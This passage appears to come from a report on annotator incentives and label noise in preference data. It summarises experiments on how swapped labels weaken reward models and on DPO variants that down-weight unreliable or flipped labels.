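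The proofs assume that annotators dislike risk, understand the pay rule and choose whatever suits them best. They also assume that extra care never gets easier as η rises, that extra quality never becomes more valuable to the buyer, that pay stays within limits, and that results on checked items are independent. The ideal η must be below 1, and the buyer must know enough about annotators' costs and attitudes to risk to set the right pay.

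Two of these assumptions matter a lot. If annotators didn't mind risk, a suitable scheme with steadily rising pay would remove the loss entirely, however few items the buyer checked. If annotators could choose only among a few levels of effort, instead of any level between 0 and 1, the loss from a bonus would shrink exponentially. Liu and colleagues cite this second result from other economists but argue that a continuous choice is more realistic. That seems right, since people can guess on 7% of the work as easily as on 10%.

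These results are theorems illustrated with simulations, and neither paper tests the two pay schemes on real annotators. The experiment with 90 people on Prolific compared kinds of test question under the same bonus. A practical drawback of steadily rising pay is that every mistake in the answer key costs someone money, whereas annotators can still earn a bonus with a moderate pass mark if the key has a few mistakes.

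### What bad labels do to a reward model

Catching careless annotators is worthwhile only if their labels make the trained model worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped preferences could reduce a model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a reference model.

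Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment showed that people often miss a swapped choice, also measured how swapped labels affect reward models. He used Anthropic's preference data, with 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. He swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a randomly chosen share of the training comparisons, then trained two small reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. He repeated the training five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma.

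Random swaps can be translated into commitment levels. A coin flip reverses a careful label half the time on average, so swapping 10% of labels has the same effect as guessing on 20% of the comparisons, or η = 0.8. The table gives the drop in DeBERTa's accuracy, which is how often it gave the higher score to the reply that people had preferred:

| Labels swapped | Equivalent share guessed | Accuracy lost |
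|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which reply gets the higher score. If 95% of careful people prefer reply A, guessing on a fifth of the comparisons shrinks the ideal gap between the two scores from 2.94 to 1.82, but A still scores higher.

Wu therefore also measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. DeBERTa's margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at about 33%. These rates correspond to guessing on about a third and two-thirds of the comparisons, respectively.

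A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, since halving every score would leave the replies in the same order, but swapping labels changed the order too. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa chose a different reply from the model trained on the original labels in 11% of the test comparisons, and with 30% swapped it did so in 20%. Some of these differences would probably occur between any two training runs. With half the labels swapped, the training data contained no information about preferences, and the model tended to give longer replies higher scores.

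Wu then used each reward model to pick the reply it scored highest from 64 that a language model had written to each of 200 prompts. The reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen replies. Their improvement over a random reply shrank as more labels were swapped, from 0.335 points with the original labels to almost nothing with half of them swapped. Yet every model trained on swapped labels gave its own choices higher scores as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen no problem.

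Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of comparisons with the highest margins (the clearest) or the 30% with the lowest (the closest). Most surprisingly, swapping the clear ones left most of the reward signal intact, but swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's choices changed in 23% of the test comparisons after the clear labels were swapped and in 40% after the close ones were.

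The commitment-level model predicts the opposite, that reversing a 95-to-5 preference should mislead a reward model far more than reversing a 55-to-45 one. Wu doesn't explain how he calculated the margins used to sort the comparisons, so the result is hard to interpret. Reversing every close call also differs from guessing, which would reverse only about half of them. The experiment is a reason not to assume that carelessness on close calls is harmless, but somebody should repeat it before buyers concentrate their checks there.

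These results come from one dataset and two models that are much smaller than commercial reward models, which Wu puts at 7 to 70 billion parameters or more. The larger of his two models tolerated more swaps, so commercial ones may tolerate even more. The original labels were also already noisy before Wu swapped any. He didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot, and no person judged the chosen replies.

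Bad labels can also go unnoticed in practice. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by GPT-4. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug months after the dataset's release by inspecting the data by hand.

### Training that allows for unreliable labels

A developer can change the training so that bad labels do less damage, instead of removing them. Two methods from 2026 do this with versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

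Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses real disagreement among annotators. It applies the Dawid-Skene method to several people's labels for each comparison, with "tie" as a third possible answer. This gives each annotator a reliability score and each comparison a most likely label. The method drops likely ties and gives each remaining comparison a weight of

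½(tanh(s) + 1)

where s is 1 if all the annotators who chose a side agree and 0 if they split evenly, after weighting each person by reliability. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the weight is 0.51.

The researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7 billion on two datasets. As a baseline, they trained the same models with each comparison's labels combined in the ordinary way, without reliability scores. They tested the models on two automatic benchmarks, which compare a model's replies with those of older GPT-4 models. The table gives the results for DPO. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length so that a model can't win just by writing more.

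| Dataset and model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, with reliability | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

They also added the method to two alternatives to DPO, SimPO and IPO, and reported AlpacaEval win rates without the length adjustment. Of 36 results, 32 improved and four got worse. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. Ordinary SimPO training on that dataset cut Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding the method raised it to 25.6%, still below its starting point.

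It's unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary combining, so it also removed many more close calls. Dropping the comparisons about which annotators felt least confident helped less, which suggests that the reliability estimates add something. But HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so the researchers treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one annotator, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. Gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that knowing who was careful helps. The method also shares the Dawid-Skene weakness of treating people with minority tastes as unreliable.

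The second method, Flipping-Aware DPO, doesn't need several labels per comparison or any information about annotators. Xu and colleagues, who presented it at the AAAI conference, assume that each label starts as a true preference and then flips with a probability ε that depends on the comparison. If p is the chance that careful people would choose the reply labelled as better, the chance of seeing that label is

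(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A small model estimates ε from features such as the length of the replies, and training alternates between this model and the chatbot. The label has no effect if ε is 0.5, and the method can treat it as reversed if ε is higher.

Most of the noise in this study was simulated. The researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of labels and compared their method with five others, including ordinary DPO. An AI judge then compared each trained model with the version from before preference training:

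| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | Best other method's win rate | Flipping-Aware DPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | none | 67.00% | 66.85% |
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 67.25% | 69.80% |
| Pythia 1B, HH Golden | none | 88.35% | 88.70% |
| Pythia 1B, HH Golden | 40% | 54.10% | 78.60% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 56.10% | 68.50% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 45.00% | 59.00% |

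The gains were large when the researchers flipped many labels and close to zero when they flipped none. The simulation also favoured the method, because the program chose which labels to flip using the same kind of formula that the method uses to find them. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow such a pattern.

Win rates can also be a poor guide to label quality. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Pythia trained with ordinary DPO distinguished preferred replies from rejected ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. Its win rate was still 64%, only three points lower than with no added flips.

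### Does better monitoring produce a better model?

Wu and Xu and colleagues corrupted existing labels, and Huang and colleagues reanalysed labels that people had already given. None of these experiments changed how a buyer supervised annotators and then compared the models trained on their work, so they don't directly show whether better monitoring improves the trained model. It plausibly would, because noisier labels made most of these models worse, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

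A buyer could test the effect on the trained model directly by randomly assigning annotators to two kinds of monitoring and giving both groups the same comparisons. The buyer would then train several models on each group's labels and have people judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Reward-model accuracy alone would be a weak measure. When Wu compared single DeBERTa models trained with and without 10% of labels swapped, a standard statistical test on the 8,552 test comparisons detected the difference only 64% of the time. Swapping 10% of labels adds as much noise as having every annotator guess on a fifth of the work, so a buyer could eliminate all of that guessing and still not detect an improvement in accuracy.
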